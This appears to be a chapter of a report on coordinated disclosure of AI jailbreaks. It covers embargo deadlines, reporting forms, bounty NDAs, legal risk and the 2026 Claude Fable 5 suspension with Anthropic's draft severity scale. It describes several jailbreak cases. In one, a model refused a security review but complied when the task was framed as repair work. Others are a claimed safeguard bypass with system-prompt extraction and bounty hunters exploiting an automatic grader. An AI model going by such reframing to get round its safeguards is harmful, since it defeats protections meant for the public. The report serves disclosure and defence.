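The Fencepost team's deadline follows a computer security custom called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, keeps quiet while the company prepares a fix (a period called an embargo), and then publishes. AI companies have adopted parts of this custom, but someone who finds a jailbreak may still have nobody to report it to, or may first have to promise never to publish.

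### From report to publication

The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch. Vendor and researcher publish together if they can, so that users learn of the flaw and the patch at the same time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped with such cases since 1988. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* calls acknowledgement within 24 to 48 hours common and publication after 45 to 90 days normal. It recommends that both sides treat the publication date as a starting point for negotiation.

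A coordinator is most useful when a flaw affects many vendors, because one researcher may not know who they all are. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or staff are short of time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, sets an embargo, and helps develop and test a patch where necessary. It also alerts "downstream" vendors, which build the affected software into their own products, and tries to get the patch to them before the public hears of the flaw. It sends the original vendor and the researcher a draft of the announcement one or two weeks before publication. The flaw usually gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue, so that everyone can tell which flaw a patch repairs.

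Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre generally publishes 45 days after the initial report, even if the vendor hasn't responded or released a patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard. If the vendor disputes the assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too. The researcher may publish her own account at any time, even during the embargo.

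CERT/CC defends publishing without a patch because, in its experience, people who see no responsible route to publication often release a flaw on their own to force the vendor to act. When CERT/CC adopted the 45-day rule in October 2000, Government Technology reported that the centre would still not publish exploits, the programs that show how to use a flaw. The deadline therefore applied to the description of a flaw and not to a working attack, which is close to the usual compromise for classifiers.

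### Project Zero's deadlines

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If a patch reaches users in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that people can install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes unless the vendor commits to releasing a patch within 14 more days. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

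The team's researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months, and some flaws were never repaired. The record since then is much better. Between February 2015, when the 14-day extension began, and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 reports. Vendors repaired 1,629 of the flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension, so only 60 became public without a patch.

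An independent researcher may not get such quick results. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines. A report from Google also presumably gets more attention than one from a student. The figures show that most vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but not that they will do so for every researcher who sets one.

The policy needs three changes before it suits content classifiers. Project Zero normally publishes its demonstration code because the code usually covers only one part of an attack, and an attacker would have to do substantial further work. A jailbreak prompt, however, may be a complete attack that anyone can copy. When the deadline passes, the researcher can publish the finding but may need to withhold the prompt for longer.

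The extra 30 days are often unnecessary. When Fencepost runs on its maker's servers, every forum gets the repaired version at once. The extra time matters when customers run their own copies of the filter, or when other companies' filters have the same weakness.

Finally, Project Zero publishes immediately if a vendor says it won't repair a flaw. The team then treats the report as an ordinary bug, which anyone may discuss. This gives vendors a reason to assess reports carefully. The rule would be sensible for a gardening filter but bad for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, because those instructions are just as dangerous even if the company decides that jailbreaks aren't security flaws.

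### Announcing a report before its details

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly announces each report about a week after sending it to the vendor. According to Willis (2025), the announcement names the vendor and the affected product and gives the date of the report and the date when the 90 days run out, but no technical details. The team mainly aims to alert downstream vendors, which may otherwise not know that a fix is coming and can be slow to pass it on to users.

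Google Project Zero keeps the announcements in a public list. On 3 November 2026, it showed 44 flaws awaiting repair within the deadline and six that had passed it. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which is some evidence that the team applies its rule evenly. The list can't yet show whether the trial gets repairs to users faster, because most entries for repaired flaws have "unknown" as the date when the first user's device was protected.

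This practice would suit classifiers. The Fencepost team could announce that it has reported a failure in Fencepost 3 and that the embargo ends on 14 October. Forum owners could then question the maker or add human moderators, and journalists could check in October whether anything had changed. If the team left out the kind of post that gets through, an evader would learn only that the filter has a weakness.

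### Adapting the process to AI

Some AI researchers have borrowed the timetable. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a team that got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data. The team told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published.

Flaws are harder to define in a classifier than in ordinary software, because developers expect a classifier to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues propose that each vendor publish a document stating what its system should achieve, where it should work and which weaknesses the vendor doesn't plan to repair. Unexpected behaviour that contradicts the document counts as a flaw. The researcher submits sample inputs and outputs, and the vendor checks first whether they support the claim and then whether the behaviour contradicts the document. If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may inspect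 the vendor's confidential data.

Suppose Fencepost's maker has promised that the filter misses at most 10% of gardening posts. The team found that it missed 12% of 500 posts, with a margin of error of 3 points, so the maker could object that the true rate may be 10%. The panel could ask for another 1,500 posts. If the rate were still 12% across all 2,000, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points, and the maker would have broken its promise.

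One weakness of the proposal is that the vendor writes the promise. Fencepost could meet a 10% target while missing 60% of the posts that name no plant or tool, because those posts are a small share of the total. A vendor could also declare a whole class of attacks out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. If enough customers use a product for something its documentation doesn't mention, the vendor has to bring that use within scope, and researchers can then report flaws in it. The clause extends the list of uses but doesn't make the promises about them stricter.

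Cattell and colleagues also want vendors to keep the samples from accepted reports and rerun them regularly, because a later version may repeat failures that an earlier one had fixed. This is particularly useful for classifiers, which companies often retrain. It would have helped with Perspective, whose scores changed without notice.

A 2024 pilot at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference, tried out the documents, the statistical reports and the independent panel. *FLARE-AI*, which shares an author with the original proposal, concludes that the pilot showed the approach is feasible at scale. But a vendor that joins such an event has already agreed to let a panel judge its product, so the pilot provides little evidence about vendors that would refuse.

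### One report for many recipients

A 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised AI flaw reporting as cumbersome and reliant on systems that don't work together. Longpre and others then built FLARE-AI, an online form that prepares one report for many recipients. Before designing it, they surveyed 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI failures.

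Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations. These numbers make jailbreak reporting look better than it is, because they count routes whether or not developers use them. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors. The numbers also include the companies' ordinary security programmes, which may accept a report about stolen customer data but not one about a jailbreak.

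The systems also collect very different information, and their forms have between seven and 53 fields. Developers told Longpre's team that they need to know the exact model version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Only two have a field for whether the researcher has published the finding or is about to, which a developer needs to know to decide how urgently to fix the problem.

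Longpre's team consulted 49 experts and found that researchers wanted a short form while recipients wanted a detailed one. The resulting form has eight steps but only six required fields. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
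2. The answers to the first two questions determine which further questions appear. A yes to the third stops the normal process and brings up instructions for contacting the proper authorities.
3. The researcher identifies the system, describes the flaw and its effects, and can add evidence, steps for reproducing it and a planned publication date.
4. The form produces a file in a standard format and suggests recipients, such as the affected developers, CERT/CC and public incident databases.
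5. The researcher either downloads the file and sends it herself or selects recipients for the form to send it to.

For example, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on three chatbots could notify all three developers at once. The system doesn't keep a central copy of the report, so an attacker can't break into one database and collect every unfixed jailbreak. It also lets developers receive the full technical details while public databases get only what is safe to publish.

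Security organisations disagree about how widely to share a flaw during an embargo. CERT/CC will tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products aren't affected. Project Zero normally tells only the vendor responsible for fixing it, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arguments about whom to include. CERT/CC's approach seems better for jailbreaks, since several developers may each have to train a classifier to stop the same attack. A researcher could reduce the risk of leaks by sending the payload only to developers whose systems she has tested, and a general description to the others.

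*FLARE-AI* doesn't yet report whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several recipients have committed to connecting their systems to the form, but its success depends on whether developers act on the reports.

### What AI companies accept

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that most people who find a jailbreak still have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper has found several jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for AI companies and governments. They wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any security reporting programmes they had.

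Google excludes jailbreaks because it considers them slow to fix, and it prefers people to use the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has no place to explain how the jailbreak works. On another form, for reporting unlawful content, Google warns that it may take no action.

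Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, that would justify a longer embargo rather than turning reports away. Google's own Project Zero applies the 90-day deadline to hardware, where repairs can be extremely difficult, but makes exceptions when necessary. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

SpaceXAI did offer an email address, and in October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. He included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. One case doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, but this report was serious and went to the address the company recommended.

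Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of known risks could later help an injured person prove negligence. This gives companies a reason not to acknowledge reports, though an overworked safety team would be just as silent. An independent coordinator could help in either case by keeping a dated record that the company received the report.

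### Confidentiality without an end date

OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bug bounties. Researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent.

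Some of this secrecy is justified, since instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after a jailbreak is fixed. But the terms also cover the fact that the jailbreak existed, how often it worked and how long the fix took. After the fix, these details would help customers and regulators far more than attackers, so an agreement that keeps them secret indefinitely mainly protects the company's reputation.

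The agreements may also leave other companies exposed. If a jailbreak for Claude also works on GPT, it isn't clear whether a participant in Anthropic's programme may tell OpenAI. In software, a coordinated embargo would normally allow a researcher to warn the second vendor privately.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that strict terms may drive people away, and that someone who refuses to sign may publish a jailbreak on social media, sell it, or not look for one at all. Hacker News users made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty, and one wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have evidence that some people reject the terms, since many jailbreakers already publish on X, but not all of them would have reported privately under better terms.

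After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic created a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the open one followed intervention by the US government. That is plausible, but the subject matter may also have mattered. Help with a cyberattack can become useless once the target patches its software, while instructions for a biological weapon don't lose their value in this way. This would justify stricter rules for the weapon instructions, but not for saying that somebody had found a jailbreak.

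Researchers should read the developer's terms before sending anything. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of a non-disclosure agreement before they report a vulnerability, because negotiating afterwards may be much harder. A useful amendment would let the researcher describe the finding without its payloads after a set date, even if the company hasn't fixed the problem.

### Who grades the report

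Companies that run bounties also decide how serious each jailbreak is, often using criteria that participants can't see. A company has reasons to choose a low severity rating, since it can then advertise that its model withstood outside testing and may feel less pressure to make an expensive repair. Gleave says that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, has seen developers dispute its assessments and set the repair timetable on their own.

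Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a severe jailbreak earns them more money and attention. Some of Anthropic's bounty hunters did best by exploiting the automatic grader. Letting researchers set the grade would be no fairer, so both sides need criteria they can see in advance and someone independent to settle disputes.

### Four changes and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make immediately.

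| Present problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements have no end date and cover everything. | Protect full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work after a repair or a set period. Let them tell governments and other affected developers. |
| Companies use unpublished criteria. | Publish criteria that an expert could apply, offer an independent appeal, and publish how often company leaders overrule it. |
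| Some programmes run for only a month or two and cover a narrow subject. | Accept reports all year, on both weapons and cyberattacks. |
| Developers may repair the same weakness separately. | Share jailbreak data and repair methods regularly, and report publicly how much they share. |

The first change would probably be the easiest for companies, since they could make it by rewriting a contract. Sharing data is harder because a leak from one company could affect them all. Publishing the criteria also carries some risk. Criteria that listed the exact details that make an answer about weapons dangerous could guide an attacker, so the public version would have to describe the level of help in more general terms.

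In the longer term, the two writers want the independent organisation that would grade jailbreaks to also act as a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearing house would check her identity and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. It would then coordinate one embargo and help her publish with credit.

A clearing house would give researchers somewhere to send a report when a developer has no inbox for it, and would make it harder for one company to suppress a finding. The comparison with CERT/CC is limited, though, because an engineer can often confirm an ordinary software flaw by running a small demonstration program, while assessing instructions for a biological weapon would require specialists and secure storage. The storage would also attract attackers. *FLARE-AI* avoids this danger by leaving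 reports with the people who send and receive them. A clearing house could reduce the risk by deleting payloads once the flaw is fixed and keeping only the scores and dates.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for an embargo that gives developers "reasonable time to fix" the flaw, but don't say how many days that is. Project Zero's experience suggests that the number matters, because vendors without a deadline often took much longer. Ninety days seems a fair starting point for a classifier on the developer's own servers, given that Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks.

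The agreement should also define what counts as a repair. For Fencepost, it might require the filter to block 95% of new posts like those it missed, while wrongly blocking no more than 3% of chess posts.

### The researcher's legal risk

Even a private report can get a researcher into trouble. To test whether a chatbot refuses forbidden requests, she has to make some, which violates the developers' usage policies. Reporting her results then gives the company evidence against her. FLARE-AI changed a heading on its form from "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the person filling it in.

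A safe harbour protects researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules. It may be a company's promise not to sue, or a provision in law. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company's promise may not cover jailbreaks if its security programme excludes them. That exclusion leaves the researcher with nowhere to report a jailbreak and possibly no legal protection. One company's promise can't bind another, so a researcher who tests chatbots from five companies needs to check five sets of terms.

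Legal protection varies by country and can come with awkward conditions. In the United States, exemptions from copyright law permit some research on protected systems. According to the *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, a French law of 2016 protects people who, in good faith, report a vulnerability only to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Someone who relies on that protection can't also tell the developer, which is normally the first step in coordinated disclosure.

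HackerOne also lists an EU rule that requires makers of digital products to adopt and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027. This should give researchers more places to report security flaws. It may not help with jailbreaks if companies continue to treat them as separate from security flaws, and requiring companies to accept reports doesn't by itself stop them from taking action against the people who submit them.

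The safest course is to get written permission before testing. The permission should name the systems, kinds of request and dates it covers, and state whether the researcher may publish and inform other developers. A researcher who wants to remain independent may not want to ask, since the company could refuse or attach conditions. She can at least use her own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop once she has enough evidence, and consult a lawyer before reporting anything severe.

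### Material that researchers may not hold

Child sexual abuse material needs entirely different treatment from most other payloads. Possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime, even if an AI system generated the image and the researcher only wanted to report the failure. *FLARE-AI* describes this as a strict-liability offence, meaning a person can be guilty without intending any harm.

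Sharing such images as evidence can therefore make matters worse, so a researcher can't put them in a gated dataset, send them to a reviewer or attach them to a bug report. She may not even be allowed to keep the complete log that would let her correct her results. Yet only one of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, the AI Incident Database, offered guidance on this material. Google's security programme directs people to a separate form for illegal content.

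The child-safety organisations that advised Longpre's team recommended reporting the evidence separately from the flaw. The evidence would go to a body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, following that body's instructions. A second report could name the affected model and state that it may produce child sexual abuse material, without including prompts or images. Some of the experts wanted to remove free-text boxes from the second report, because a detailed description might also be illegal to distribute.

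These restrictions make it hard for outsiders to test whether a safeguard works. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. Such an exception protects only the people it authorises. Anyone else who tests an image generator should get legal advice first, because she may possess a forbidden image as soon as it appears on her screen.

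## Severity ratings and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a private report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models, and the company took both offline for everyone. Few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had seen the report. Much of the argument that followed was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic published a draft severity scale in early July.

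### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that blocked dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably couldn't make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

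Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawn from more than half a dozen people involved. It reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

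At 1 pm on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 pm. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had suspended both models for everyone.

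Senior engineers from Anthropic then went to Washington. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible, but they eventually accepted less. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

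### Who had seen the evidence

The public learned about the jailbreak in stages, mostly from people who disputed its importance.

| Date | Who had the report | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon and US officials | Nothing about it |
| 12 June | Also Anthropic | Anthropic's description of a narrow technique that found minor, known vulnerabilities |
| 13–15 June | Also Katie Moussouris, and possibly other experts | Her summary of the experiment, and the wording of the prompt |
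| 30 June | The same | Anthropic's fuller account, which named weaker models that did equally well |

Moussouris, the security expert whom Anthropic had asked for an appraisal, described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output by hand into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

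She believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the report, but a reporter interviewed by PBS mentioned "a lot of cybersecurity experts who have seen the report". The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), called it the White House's report, while most other accounts attribute it to Amazon. Amazon appears never to have published it, and wouldn't confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested Fable 5.

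The prompt, however, was only a few words long, and Kahn (2026) had printed it in a Fortune headline by 15 June. This reversed the usual compromise, because readers got the prompt but not the test code, the model's answers or the success rate, which they would have needed to judge it. Printing the prompt probably did little harm, since programmers make the same request every day. But a reader who tried it on Fable 5 after 1 July and saw the new classifier block it would have learned nothing about what the Amazon researchers had found.

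### Conflicting accounts

Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low estimate of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of 12 June, it complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic added a detail it had left out of the first statement, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris had already said on 13 June that someone could turn the output into such code in several further steps.

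The omission matters less if Anthropic's later tests were sound. In those tests, every model could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and published only the result.

The comparison also doesn't fully answer the government's concern. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not meet the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the model behind the filter was more worrying than the vulnerabilities in the report. If one ordinary request could get through, another might reach something worse. Anthropic answered that the technique had only entered the safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before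 the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That makes a broad failure less likely, but the officials were right that a filter can fail against attacks its testers haven't tried.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused", according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic*. Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to the company denied this. It also reports Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had told Axios only that the government did not object, a weaker claim. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and nobody published the correspondence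 that would settle either point.

Amazon said little in its own defence. A spokesperson told several outlets that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, so it is unclear whether he wanted action against Anthropic in particular. Amazon sold access to Anthropic's models and had invested at least $13 billion in the company, so the suspension cost Amazon money too.

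Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. About 100 of them, from companies including Google, Nvidia and Adobe, according to Kahn, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that several other models could review code for security flaws in a similar way. The letter is useful evidence about those models, which the signatories use at work, but it doesn't confirm what the report contained. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed.

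Kahn also gives the best reason to take the finding seriously. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses in someone else's code. Moussouris didn't deny that attackers could benefit, but she argued that defenders benefit more and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

Moussouris's prediction was partly correct. Anthropic says the new classifier stops more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this result, and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5 and so would have to work with the slower tool. Neither she nor Anthropic measured how much defensive work the new classifier interrupts.

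The government's handling drew criticism even from people who favour regulation. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner said that some models may warrant export restrictions, but that such decisions need clear rules and a transparent process. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it cited powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Neither objection depends on the severity of the jailbreak, and the government could still owe the public some evidence of the danger even if it was right about it.

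Axios reported that the administration regarded Moussouris, the reviewer Anthropic chose, as a "radical Democrat". Her politics probably made officials less willing to accept her verdict, though they have no bearing on whether the paper contained new vulnerabilities.

### Pliny's claims in June

Besides Amazon's claimed jailbreak, there was one from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for breaking chatbot safeguards. He announced in June that he had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, he said he had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots as evidence, along with what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it.

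Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Schneier (2026), however, wrote without qualification in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks "within days". CyberScoop reports that Amazon's claims and those of a second researcher, whom it doesn't name, had alarmed the administration.

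The system prompt adds little to the argument, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't count their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk. The screenshots matter more, but they can't show how many attempts failed or whether the information was correct and hard to find elsewhere. Some of the disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. If it covers any answer the developer meant to block, Pliny may well have had one, but Anthropic was using a narrower meaning that also requires the answer to be seriously useful to an attacker. The LessWrong author dealt with this problem by having a biologist read some of the answers. An independent review of Pliny's answers could have shown the public which side was closer to the truth.

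### How the draft scale works

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The result was a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and it has four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score, 4, means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
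- *Breadth* is the range of targets and kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to produce a working attack, once the attacker knows the technique.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

A scorer begins with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, or informational. Otherwise the scorer adds the four numbers:

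total = G + B + W + D

Here G is capability gain, B is breadth, W is ease of weaponization and D is discoverability. The total determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with CJS-1 to CJS-4 labeled low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer may not lower the calculated level, but may raise it if, for example, no repair is likely soon or the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

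*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the draft's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A prompt that obtains a simple database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0, because it gives the attacker nothing new.

The draft uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because the vulnerability is famous and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have changed.

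### How publication raises the rating

The severity rating depends partly on what the researcher does, because it includes discoverability. A technique gets the full score if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Techniques that testers could find with ordinary effort score in between.

Suppose that someone adapts the scale to gardening, and a team finds a jailbreak that makes the chess chatbot design better rose gardens than any other tool can. The team could report it privately or post it online:

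| Axis | Kept confidential by a trusted reporter | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | G | G |
| Breadth | B | B |
| Ease of weaponization | W | W |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score |
| Total | G + B + W | G + B + W + the full score |

Posting the jailbreak raises its total by the full discoverability score, but its severity level goes up only if the new total reaches the next boundary. Posting doesn't change what the chatbot can do, or the ease of weaponization, which is scored as if the attacker already has the technique. A jailbreak with no capability gain remains CJS-0 however widely it spreads.

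Counting discoverability in the ratings is reasonable for deciding how quickly to act. Anthropic plans to use the ratings to set its response, and a public jailbreak is more urgent than one that only a careful researcher knows. But it makes the ratings much less suitable for comparing products. A company that makes every tester sign a permanent non-disclosure agreement will tend to get lower severity ratings than a rival that lets testers publish, even if their products have identical flaws. Product comparisons should leave out discoverability or show it separately.

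The rule also gives researchers a way to put pressure on companies. If a company does little about a confidential report because the jailbreak has a low rating, the researcher can raise the rating by publishing. But publishing creates part of the danger that the higher rating reflects. A repair deadline, agreed when she reports the jailbreak, would give the company a reason to act without publication.

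Publishing the harmful output can instead lower the jailbreak's severity rating. If the researcher had posted the Log4Shell vulnerability, defenders would have added it to their scanners, and a later jailbreak that found it would eventually have scored zero. But attackers could have exploited the vulnerability in the meantime. A falling score therefore shows that the jailbreak adds less to what is already public, but publication may still have done harm.

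The draft's scoring rules conflict when a trusted reporter keeps an easily found technique confidential. A technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public" gets the full discoverability score, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Amazon's finding arguably met both criteria until the press printed the prompt. The safer reading is that confidentiality lowers the score only if other people are unlikely to find the technique on their own.

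### Who scores, and against what

The scale would not have settled the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain, the axis that comes first. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models implies a capability gain of zero, and therefore a rating of CJS-0. An official who believed that the technique gave access to the power of Mythos would have scored it at least 1. The other axes count once capability gain is above zero, and the prompt scores highly for discoverability, so a one-point disagreement about capability gain could change the total by much more than one point.

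The choice of scorer therefore matters a great deal. The draft allows a scorer to raise a level when the rubric understates the risk, but doesn't specify who makes that judgement. The calculated result is a floor, so a company can't lower it afterwards, but it can still choose a low score for capability gain at the start. The partners that Anthropic named also build or sell AI models, and Amazon was both a partner and the source of the report. Techzine noted that OpenAI was missing from the list and warned that rules written by Anthropic could lock the industry in to Anthropic's approach. The independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be a better scorer.

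Because the baseline moves, the rating of an old jailbreak falls as rival models improve, even if nobody repairs the filter. Moussouris expected many foreign and openly released models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she was right, a jailbreak rated high in June could be rated informational by the following spring. The lower rating would correctly measure what the jailbreak adds. But if ten chatbots can all help with the same attack, a jailbreak of any one of them may score zero because the other nine offer the same help, though the world is no safer. A rating should include its date and the tools used for comparison, and a regulator should also look at what the models can do in total.

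Outsiders can check part of a severity score without seeing the jailbreak. In June, the central claim was that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. To test it, an outsider would have needed the code samples and a list of the vulnerabilities in them, but not the prompt that worked on Fable 5. Many of those vulnerabilities were already public, and the researchers had planted the rest, so publishing the samples would have carried little risk. Readers would still have had to trust someone's account of what Fable 5 had found.

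Breadth is harder to verify, because someone has to try the technique on many tasks. A reviewer could do this confidentially and publish the number of tasks attempted and completed. For ease of weaponization, the developer could publish the number of attempts and the amount of manual work. Moussouris's summary mentions the manual work but not the number of attempts. A search can find a jailbreak that is already public, but there is no way to prove that a confidential one hasn't leaked.

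Readers can't make any of these checks from a bare label such as "CJS-2". The scorer should at least publish the four numbers with a reason for each. Readers who think the capability gain is 3 rather than 1 could then recalculate the total. They could also see whether a high rating came from a powerful technique known to a few people or a modest one known to everybody, which the sum can hide.

### A jailbreak withheld in July

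In July 2026, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it, partly because he feared that publishing it would lead to further government bans on models. This was in addition to the usual concern, which Bisconti and colleagues had about their poems, that readers might misuse a published payload.

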